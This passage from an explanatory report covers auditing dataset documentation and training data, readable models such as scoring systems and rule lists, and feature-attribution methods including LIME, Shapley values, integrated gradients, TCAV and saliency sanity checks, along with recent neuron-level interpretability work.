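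More recent studies measure what model documentation includes. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 Hugging Face model cards described the model's architecture, while about 20% included any information on interpretability. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines machine-readable inventories of what goes into a model, and finds that only 2.87% of models with no information on licence, dataset or paper had any on technical limitations.

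Public summaries of AI medical devices often leave out who was studied, even though a regulator reviews the devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Only 4.5% gave the demographic characteristics of the people studied. Separate results for groups such as men and women appeared in 2.5% of summaries from before 2021 and 19.3% of later ones. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, looked at the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Sex, race or ethnicity appeared in 45.8% of the summaries, but race or ethnicity appeared in only 15.5%.

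Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that manufacturers submit more to the regulator than the public sees, so the gaps these audits found in public summaries do not mean that reviewers ignored the issue. Still, a hospital choosing a device has to take the matter on trust. European hospitals are in a similar position, since *A trustworthy AI reality-check* found no public information on training data collection or patient characteristics for most of the radiology products it examined.

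The information in a dataset's documentation may be false. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. Its paper, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), reports licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% on popular hosting sites. Licences are easier to check than most entries in a datasheet, because the original terms are often public.

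### What a full record can leave out

People usually make datasets through a series of improvised decisions. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that documentation then presents this process as a clean, linear story, which hides that the makers could have chosen otherwise. Suppose the developer of the face dataset began with 1,200 photographs and discarded 200 because two labellers disagreed about them. The developer could truthfully report that both labellers agreed on every photograph in the dataset, but readers would not learn that it lacks ambiguous faces or that a model trained on it may do badly on them.

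Researchers often measure labellers' agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examines XTREMESPEECH, a dataset of extreme speech from four countries, with otherwise exemplary documentation. In the Kenyan part, kappa was 0.13. If there were two equally common labels, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.13 would mean that labellers agreed on only 56.5% of items. The documentation covers the dataset as a whole, so a reader who used it to judge the Kenyan labels would have been misled. Reporting agreement for each country and language, as well as overall, would prevent this.

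A record can also go out of date. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet with each new version of a dataset, but concede that this is hard when the data change often. None of the 100 download pages that Rondina and colleagues checked explained what happened to older versions. If a developer trained a model on the March version of a dataset and the page describes the October version, a reader may be unable to find the right description.

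### Checking the record against the data

In an earlier version of the datasheets proposal, from January 2020, Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets are not intended "to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Someone else has to check a datasheet's accuracy, and the most direct way is to inspect the data.

*The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes three parts of such an audit. The first is to profile the data by counting labels and missing values within each group. The second is to look for proxies, features that reveal a sensitive attribute, as a postcode can reveal race. The third is to compare the people and situations in the data with those the model will be used on. Profiling the face data would produce the joint table of group and emotion even if the datasheet omitted it. An auditor can also have new people label some of the photographs and check whether their labels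 match the original ones.

The auditor may need only a random sample of the dataset. Suppose the developer falsely claims that each of the four combinations of group and emotion has 250 photographs. If the claim were true, a random sample of 100 would contain about 25 happy people from group A, give or take four or five. A sample from the real dataset would contain about 45, far too many to explain by chance. But the auditor must draw the sample, because the developer could easily pick a balanced one.

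### Checking which data a model learned from

An accurately documented dataset does not prove that the model was trained on it. The developer could show the auditor a balanced set of 1,000 photographs after training the model on the unbalanced set. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) also argues that documentation alone does not let anyone trace a contribution to a particular change in a system. It draws on software security, where developers use public logs and cryptographic attestations to show that nobody has tampered with a program.

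The simplest of these tools is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing one pixel in one photograph changes the code. If the developer publishes the code before training, an auditor can later confirm that the dataset they receive is the same file. But a matching code does not show that the developer trained on that file, or on that file alone.

To show that a model was trained on the listed photographs, the developer can let an auditor repeat part of the training. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which photographs the training used between saves, and in what order. The auditor picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved weights on the listed photographs, and checks whether the result matches the next saved weights. The match need only be close, because results differ slightly between computers.

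How much this proves depends on how many intervals the auditor repeats. If the developer secretly used other data in 10 of 100 intervals, five random checks would miss all 10 about 58% of the time, and 20 checks would miss them about 10% of the time. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that needs less computation. A network tends to fit examples unusually well just after training on them, so an auditor can check whether the saved weights show this effect for the listed examples. The researchers' procedures caught all the attacks known from earlier work on the problem. The auditor still needs access to the data and the saved weights, which many companies would refuse to give.

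A zero-knowledge proof could avoid that difficulty by letting the developer prove cryptographically that a computation ran correctly on the data behind a published hash, without revealing the data. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training itself, which has made the method impractical for large models. Some processors can instead sign a statement of which program and data they loaded. This takes less computation, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip.

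Without the developer's cooperation, an outsider can try membership inference, which relies on models often being more confident about examples from their training data. Someone who suspects that a model was trained on their photograph could test whether it is unusually confident about that photograph. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can tell how often such a test raises a false alarm. Measuring that would require an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the photograph, which outsiders do not have.

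The objection has less force for people who prepare before they publish. They can make 1,000 versions of a picture with different random marks, publish one chosen at random and keep the rest secret. A model that was not trained on the published version would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting it better than all the others. A negative result proves little, since a model may have been trained on the picture without retaining a detectable trace of it. Outsiders who want proof that a model was not trained on certain data therefore still need the developer to open up the training process.

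## Methods for showing which features a model uses

An auditor who has confirmed which photographs a developer used to train a model still does not know which features the model learned from them. To find out, somebody has to examine the model. People can read some models directly. For the rest, analysts probe the trained model to work out what its predictions depend on.

### Models that people can read directly

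The model of happy and sad faces is linear, so it multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. Its formula, 2.197*g* + 1.735*m*, shows that group (*g*) counts for more than the mouth (*m*). Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

A scoring system is a linear model with small whole numbers as weights, so a person can calculate the score by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents one, learned from data, that estimates the chance that someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. People get one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record of arrests, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. They lose a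 point if they are 40 or older.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

For a person with no prior arrests, the estimate is 50.0% on release at age 20, 26.9% at 30 and 11.9% at 45. These figures show how much age changes the estimate, so anyone who thinks it should matter less can object to that specifically.

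A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the reader follows until one applies. Rudin gives an example from an algorithm called CORELS, which predicts arrest within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
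- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where the analyst chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, the best list includes an extra rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Small decision trees are readable in the same way, but size matters. According to Rudin, older tree-building methods may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Linear models have the same problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can take in hundreds or thousands of weights.

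### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, developers should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. The main argument is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where. If an explanation were perfectly faithful, meaning that it matched exactly what the model does, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.

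An explanation can predict a model's answers well and still name the wrong features. In American arrest data, age and criminal history are correlated with race. A rule based on race could therefore imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history, and a defendant who read the rule would be misled about which features the model uses.

Rudin's other arguments concern the people who use the model. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, takes in more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider it separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know about this omission, which they could see in a readable model.

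Rudin disputes the common claim that readable models are less accurate when the data come as tables of meaningful features. On records from Broward County in Florida, the three rules above had about the same error rates as COMPAS. This suggests that secrecy added no accuracy, but it is little evidence about complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, by Rudin's own account, it would be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 contest held by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, but readable models performed as well as the black boxes, and one that Rudin helped to build won a prize.

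Rudin's explanation is that a finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model, which is a good reason to look for one.

Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, neural networks were clearly more accurate than logistic regression. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model with 5 to 10 features is unsuitable for text. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, where a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing. Rudin and colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, but harder to train.

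Readable models generally take more computation and expertise to build. Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, this extra work is a smaller burden than a flawed model, and suggests requiring organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate readable alternatives are. A lender could easily make that comparison for the loan model, which has six meaningful inputs. The case for readable models is less settled for scans and photographs, where developers commonly use networks that nobody can read.

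### Permutation importance

For models that people cannot read, analysts can choose among several methods, each of which answers a different question.

| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much does the model's accuracy depend on this feature? | One score per feature for the whole model |
| LIME | Which parts of this input most affected the prediction? | A short list of words or image patches |
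| Shapley values | How much did each feature move this prediction from the average? | One score per feature for each case |
| Gradients | Which pixels would change the output most if altered slightly? | A heat map |
| Integrated gradients | How much did each pixel move the output from that for a blank image? | A heat map whose scores add up |
| TCAV | Does a concept that a person has named push the model towards a class? | A share of the images in that class |

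Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, requires the model and a set of labelled cases, preferably ones held out from training. The analyst measures the model's accuracy on these cases, shuffles the values of one feature among them while leaving everything else unchanged, and measures the accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is the feature's importance. Analysts usually repeat the shuffle several times and average the results.

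On held-out photographs with the same composition as the 1,000 faces, the model is right 90% of the time. Shuffling group reduces this to about 50%, because the model's answers always follow group and the shuffled values are unrelated to emotion. The importance of group is therefore about 40 percentage points. Shuffling the mouth changes none of the answers, so its importance is zero. The mouth does affect the model's confidence, so an error measure that included confidence would give it a positive score. Either way, the scores would reveal the shortcut to anyone who knows that group should be irrelevant. But they describe performance over a whole dataset and don't explain why the model misclassified a particular photograph, which its owner would want to know.

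### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, to explain one prediction of any model. It relies on the idea that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and yet behave simply for inputs close to the one in question. The program works in five steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that people can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
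2. It creates many variations by removing random selections of parts, for example by turning patches grey.
3. It runs the model on every variation and records the output.
4. It gives each variation a weight, which is larger the closer the variation is to the original.
5. It fits a small linear model that predicts the outputs from which parts are present.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation *g* that minimises

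Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*), with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *f* is the model under examination, *x* is the original input and *z* is a variation. The list *z*′ has a 1 for each part that the variation keeps and a 0 for each part it lacks. *D* measures the distance between the original and the variation, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The first term therefore measures the explanation's error, giving most weight to variations close to the original. The second, Ω, penalises complex explanations. For texts and images, Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of parts, such as 10. The user sees those parts, each with a weight for or against the prediction.

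The parts chosen to represent an input limit what LIME can express. If a model classifies photographs as retro because they are sepia-toned, no selection of patches can show this. LIME seems to find the right features, at least for simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most 10 words of any product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

LIME also exposed a shortcut in a more complex classifier, which sorted internet posts into Christian and atheist ones. The classifier was right for 94.0% of held-out posts, but it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. When the researchers removed many of the misleading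 words and trained another version, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME helps people recognise a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The researchers then showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

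| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The classifier was bad, so the students were right to trust it less. However, there was no comparison group that answered the questions twice without explanations, and some students may have changed their minds just from looking at the pictures again. The students also didn't see explanations of a good classifier, and LIME might have lowered their trust in that one too.

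### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, applies them to a prediction, with features in place of members. How much a feature changes the prediction can depend on which other features the model already has. SHAP therefore imagines the features arriving one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order of arrival. The score of feature *i* is

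φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset *S* that does not contain *i*. |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and an exclamation mark denotes a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have their actual values for this case and the others vary. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*.

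Lundberg and Lee show that no other method of adding up feature scores meets three conditions:

- The scores and the average output add up to the prediction.
- A missing feature gets a score of zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

For the smiling face from group B, *F* contains only group and mouth. Half of the 1,000 faces belong to each group and half of them smile, so *g* and *m* both average zero. Averaging out each feature independently of the other gives these outputs:

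| Features with their actual values | Average log-odds of happy |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Group only | −2.197 |
| Mouth only | +1.735 |
| Both | −0.462 |

The two features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. Adding group first changes the output from 0 to −2.197. Adding it second changes the output from +1.735 to −0.462. Both changes are −2.197, so that is group's Shapley value. The same calculation for the mouth gives +1.735, and the two scores add up to −0.462, or a 39% chance of being happy. The order makes no difference because the model is linear. In a linear model, each score is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

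These scores show that the smile pushed the prediction towards "happy", but that belonging to group B pushed it further towards "sad". The smile multiplied the odds of "happy" by 5.7, and belonging to group B divided them by 9. A reader who knows that people in group B are no sadder than anyone else can conclude that the model used a shortcut here and can dispute the answer. To find out where the shortcut came from, the reader also needs the table of emotions by group in the training data.

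The scores also depend on how the analyst averages out the missing features. Only 22% of the faces from group B smile, so a face's group provides information about its mouth. If *v* takes this into account, the Shapley values become −3.298 for group and +2.836 for the mouth, which still add up to −0.462. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values this way, but often approximate them by treating the features as independent, because this is easier to compute.

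Even so, the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. The six features of the loan model have 64 subsets, while 30 features would have more than a billion. Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, which means that no known method stays fast for every model as features are added. Programs therefore use approximations. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does, but with different weights. For *M* features, a subset of size *s* gets the weight

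(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*) ]

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is largest for subsets that contain almost none of the features or almost all of them. Lundberg and Lee prove that a fit to all the subsets with these weights yields the Shapley values. Tree SHAP is a separate version for models made of decision trees.

### Heat maps for images

In a photograph the input features are pixels, and the score of a single pixel means little, so programs display the scores as a heat map over the picture. The simplest kind shows gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that gradients describe only the effect of small changes and so do not quite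 explain the output.

The difference matters most when a model is confident. The face model gives a smiling face from group A a 98% chance of being happy and a smiling face from group B a 39% chance. A small change in *g* would alter the first probability about one-thirteenth as much as the second. Yet group has the same weight in both cases and contributes just as much to the log-odds.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, address this by covering the whole distance between the image and a baseline, often a black picture. The program generates a series of images that gradually change from the baseline *b* to the actual image *x*, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by the pixel's total change:

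score of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. In the face example, the probability is 50% at a baseline where *g* and *m* are both zero. Group subtracts 54 percentage points and the mouth adds 43, which gives the model's 39%. The analyst has to choose the baseline carefully, since any pixel that has the same value in both images scores zero. With a black baseline, a black object could determine the answer and still score zero.

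Lapuschkin and colleagues used another method, layer-wise relevance propagation. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from the layer below into a single number, its activation, and passes it on. The method starts with the output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

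With this method, the researchers compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistical summaries of small areas of the image. Both were good at finding horses. The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45% and the network 81.60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average precision is 100% if a classifier ranks every picture with a horse above every picture without one.

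In the heat maps, the important pixels for the network were on the horse and rider. For the older classifier, they were in the bottom left corner, where the photograph had a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this when creating the benchmark. The researchers then removed the tag from a picture of a horse, and the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added a tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the network. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they changed only the suspected feature, and the older classifier's answer changed with it.

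Checking heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups them by similar patterns. It found four patterns in the older classifier's heat maps for horses. One centred on a horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The program also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked the heat maps by eye. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue borders that appeared when the researchers padded sky photographs to make them square.

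### Testing for a concept that people can name

A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but it may not show what about them matters. If the pixels around a mouth are important, the network could be using the smile, lipstick or skin colour. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets an analyst test one such concept at a time. Suppose an auditor suspects that a network trained on the raw photographs associates group B with sadness. The auditor would do the following:

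1. Collect examples of the concept, such as 100 photographs of people from group B, and a random set of photographs for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one of its layers.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the examples of the concept, is the concept activation vector.
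4. Take photographs that show the class in question, say 500 sad faces, and calculate for each one whether the output for "sad" rises when the activations move slightly in that direction.
5. Report the share of photographs for which it rises.

If the output rises for 430 of the 500 sad faces, the TCAV score is 0.86. The auditor then repeats the test with other random sets, some of which replace the concept examples, to check that the score is not due to chance.

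TCAV can help when a dataset has no demographic labels, because the auditor needs only a modest number of examples of the concept rather than a label for every training photograph. But the auditor has to suspect the concept in advance, and would probably not have thought to test the horse classifier for source tags.

### Reading learned features inside networks in 2026

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find a network's learned features by working out what its internal parts do, without naming the features beforehand. Most recent work in the field concerns language models, which developers train to predict the next piece of a text, rather than models that classify loans or scans.

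For years, many researchers thought neurons were unsuitable units to study because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate a model's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The drawback is that researchers then study an approximation of the model.

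Several studies in 2026 have revived interest in neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons give as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job.

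In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than distinguishing between closely related passages, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

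In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The remaining cases can still include neurons that are used for unrelated subjects. For example, one neuron contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it counts as contributing one concept each time.

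Even a reader who understood each neuron would struggle to follow a whole prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. No reader could check that many one by one, so any usable explanation would have to summarise them, and the summary could be wrong even if the description of every neuron was right.

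Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks and now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

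Cammarata's results for image classifiers are more relevant to supervised models. In the original InceptionV1, a network that classifies everyday photographs, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata changed the network's architecture, but not its size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. If the same changes worked for medical images, an auditor might be able to look through a network's neurons and discover that one responds to the type of scanner, without having suspected it beforehand.

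## Where feature explanations mislead

Readable neurons may one day help auditors of medical classifiers, but for now most people who want to know which features a model uses rely on feature attribution methods. These always return scores or a heat map, even when the result is wrong or measures something other than what the reader wanted to know.

### Credit for features that the model ignores

Suppose the developer of the face classifier trains a version that uses only the group. Its log-odds of happy are 2.197*g*, so everybody in group B gets the same answer, smiling or not. The mouth can still have a nonzero Shapley value, depending on how the analyst averages out the missing features, even though the model ignores it.

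In the 1,000 photographs, 78% of people in group A smile and 22% of people in group B do, which gives *g* and *m* a correlation of 0.56. Both features take the values +1 and −1 and average zero, so the average of *g* among smiling people is also 0.56. If the analyst knows only that a person smiles, the model's expected output is therefore 2.197 × 0.56 = 1.230, although the mouth has no effect on the model. For the smiling face from group B, the two ways of averaging give these outputs:

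| Features with their actual values | Average log-odds, using the correlation | Average log-odds, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Group only | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Mouth only | +1.230 | 0 |
| Both | −2.197 | −2.197 |

In the middle column, adding the mouth first changes the output by +1.230, and adding it second changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, +0.62. Group gets the average of −2.197 and −3.427, which is −2.81, and the two scores add up to −2.197 as they should. In the last column, the mouth gets zero and group gets −2.197. A reader who saw +0.62 would probably think the smile had helped, but a frown would have produced the same answer.

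Researchers call Shapley values conditional or observational if they account for correlations between features, and interventional or marginal if they ignore them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each kind suits a different purpose. They trained a model on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to 10 of them, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one assigned importance to features that had little or no effect on the model's predictions.

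The second experiment favoured the conditional ranking. It used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. A model may use one gene from a correlated group and ignore others that matter just as much. The conditional ranking spread importance across the genes in such groups and recovered more of the 40.

The main objection to the interventional version is that it tests the model on impossible cases. A loan's monthly instalment follows almost entirely from the amount, the interest rate and the number of months. Combining one borrower's amount with another's instalment describes a loan that could not exist. The model had no such loans to learn from, so there is no reason to expect its output to be sensible. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated features in which many of the test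 points lie well outside the training data.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because of these impossible cases. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, because the conditional one treats association as causation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise, intervening on features only within plausible combinations.

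For an applicant who wants to know why a model refused a loan, the interventional version seems better, since the question is about the model. The conditional version can help an auditor, because it may reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that the developer left out. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can also discover this by simply checking which features correlate with the sensitive one.

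### Features that a model uses as corrections

Even an accurate feature importance score can lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model would compare each patient's reading with what is typical for that age. Shapley values, LIME, permutation importance and integrated gradients would all assign some importance to age, even though age alone cannot predict the disease. A doctor who knew that the disease was unrelated to age might then reject a good model.

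The same could happen with faces. If the mouths of people in group B curved upwards at rest, a good model would use group to correct for this, and group would get a non-zero score, as it does in the model with the shortcut. A reader couldn't tell from the score alone which of the two models it came from. The table of emotions by group would help, because a model can't learn to use group as a sign of emotion from data in which the two are unrelated.

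A defender of these methods could reply that the scores are faithful, since the model does use age, and that the doctor's inference is wrong. Haufe and colleagues answer that people use explanations precisely to make such inferences. They also point out that readable models have the same problem, because the weight on age in a simple linear model would look just as suspicious. They propose that researchers define a correct explanation for each use, then test methods on artificial data where they know the right answer.

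### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map may look right without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to detect this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heat maps from before and after. In the second, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method explains what a network has learned, the maps being compared should be very different in each test.

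Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which bases its map on one of the network's last layers, both passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients to produce cleaner pictures, failed the first test because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without a trained model.

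With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several parts of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. One reason the outline remained is that the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture itself shows up in the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that integrated gradients and several related methods did respond to randomisation without this multiplication.

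Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures affected the result. In standard test images, the object is often alone in the centre, so trained and untrained networks might both produce maps that highlight it, and the trained network's map would be correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one set of categories. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network, but both objects with an untrained one.

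This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests may be too weak to show which method is better. The practical problem remains, because when a map highlights the object in an ordinary photograph, an untrained network might have produced the same map.

### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

Suppose a loan model adds 0.10 to the log-odds of default for each percentage point of interest and 0.02 for each month of the loan. One applicant's loan has an interest rate 2 points above average and a term 24 months longer than average. Gradients rank interest first, because 0.10 is more than 0.02. Interventional Shapley values rank the term first, because 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 is more than 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. Both rankings are correct, but gradients measure the effect of a one-unit change in each feature, while Shapley values measure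 the effect of this applicant's differences from the average.

Explanation methods often conflict in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. When two methods disagree about a complex network, it may be unclear whether they measure different things or one of them is wrong.

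*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can make the same mistake. The approach also requires training a new model, so it can't settle a dispute about a decision an existing model has already made.

### What attributions cannot reveal

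Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on every method that has two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or a black image.
- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

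Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range that interests the reader. Its second assumption is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration inside that range while following straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this second condition.

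Now take any two ways in which the output could respond to the feature within the range, such as rising or falling. The theorem says that any test based only on the scores satisfies

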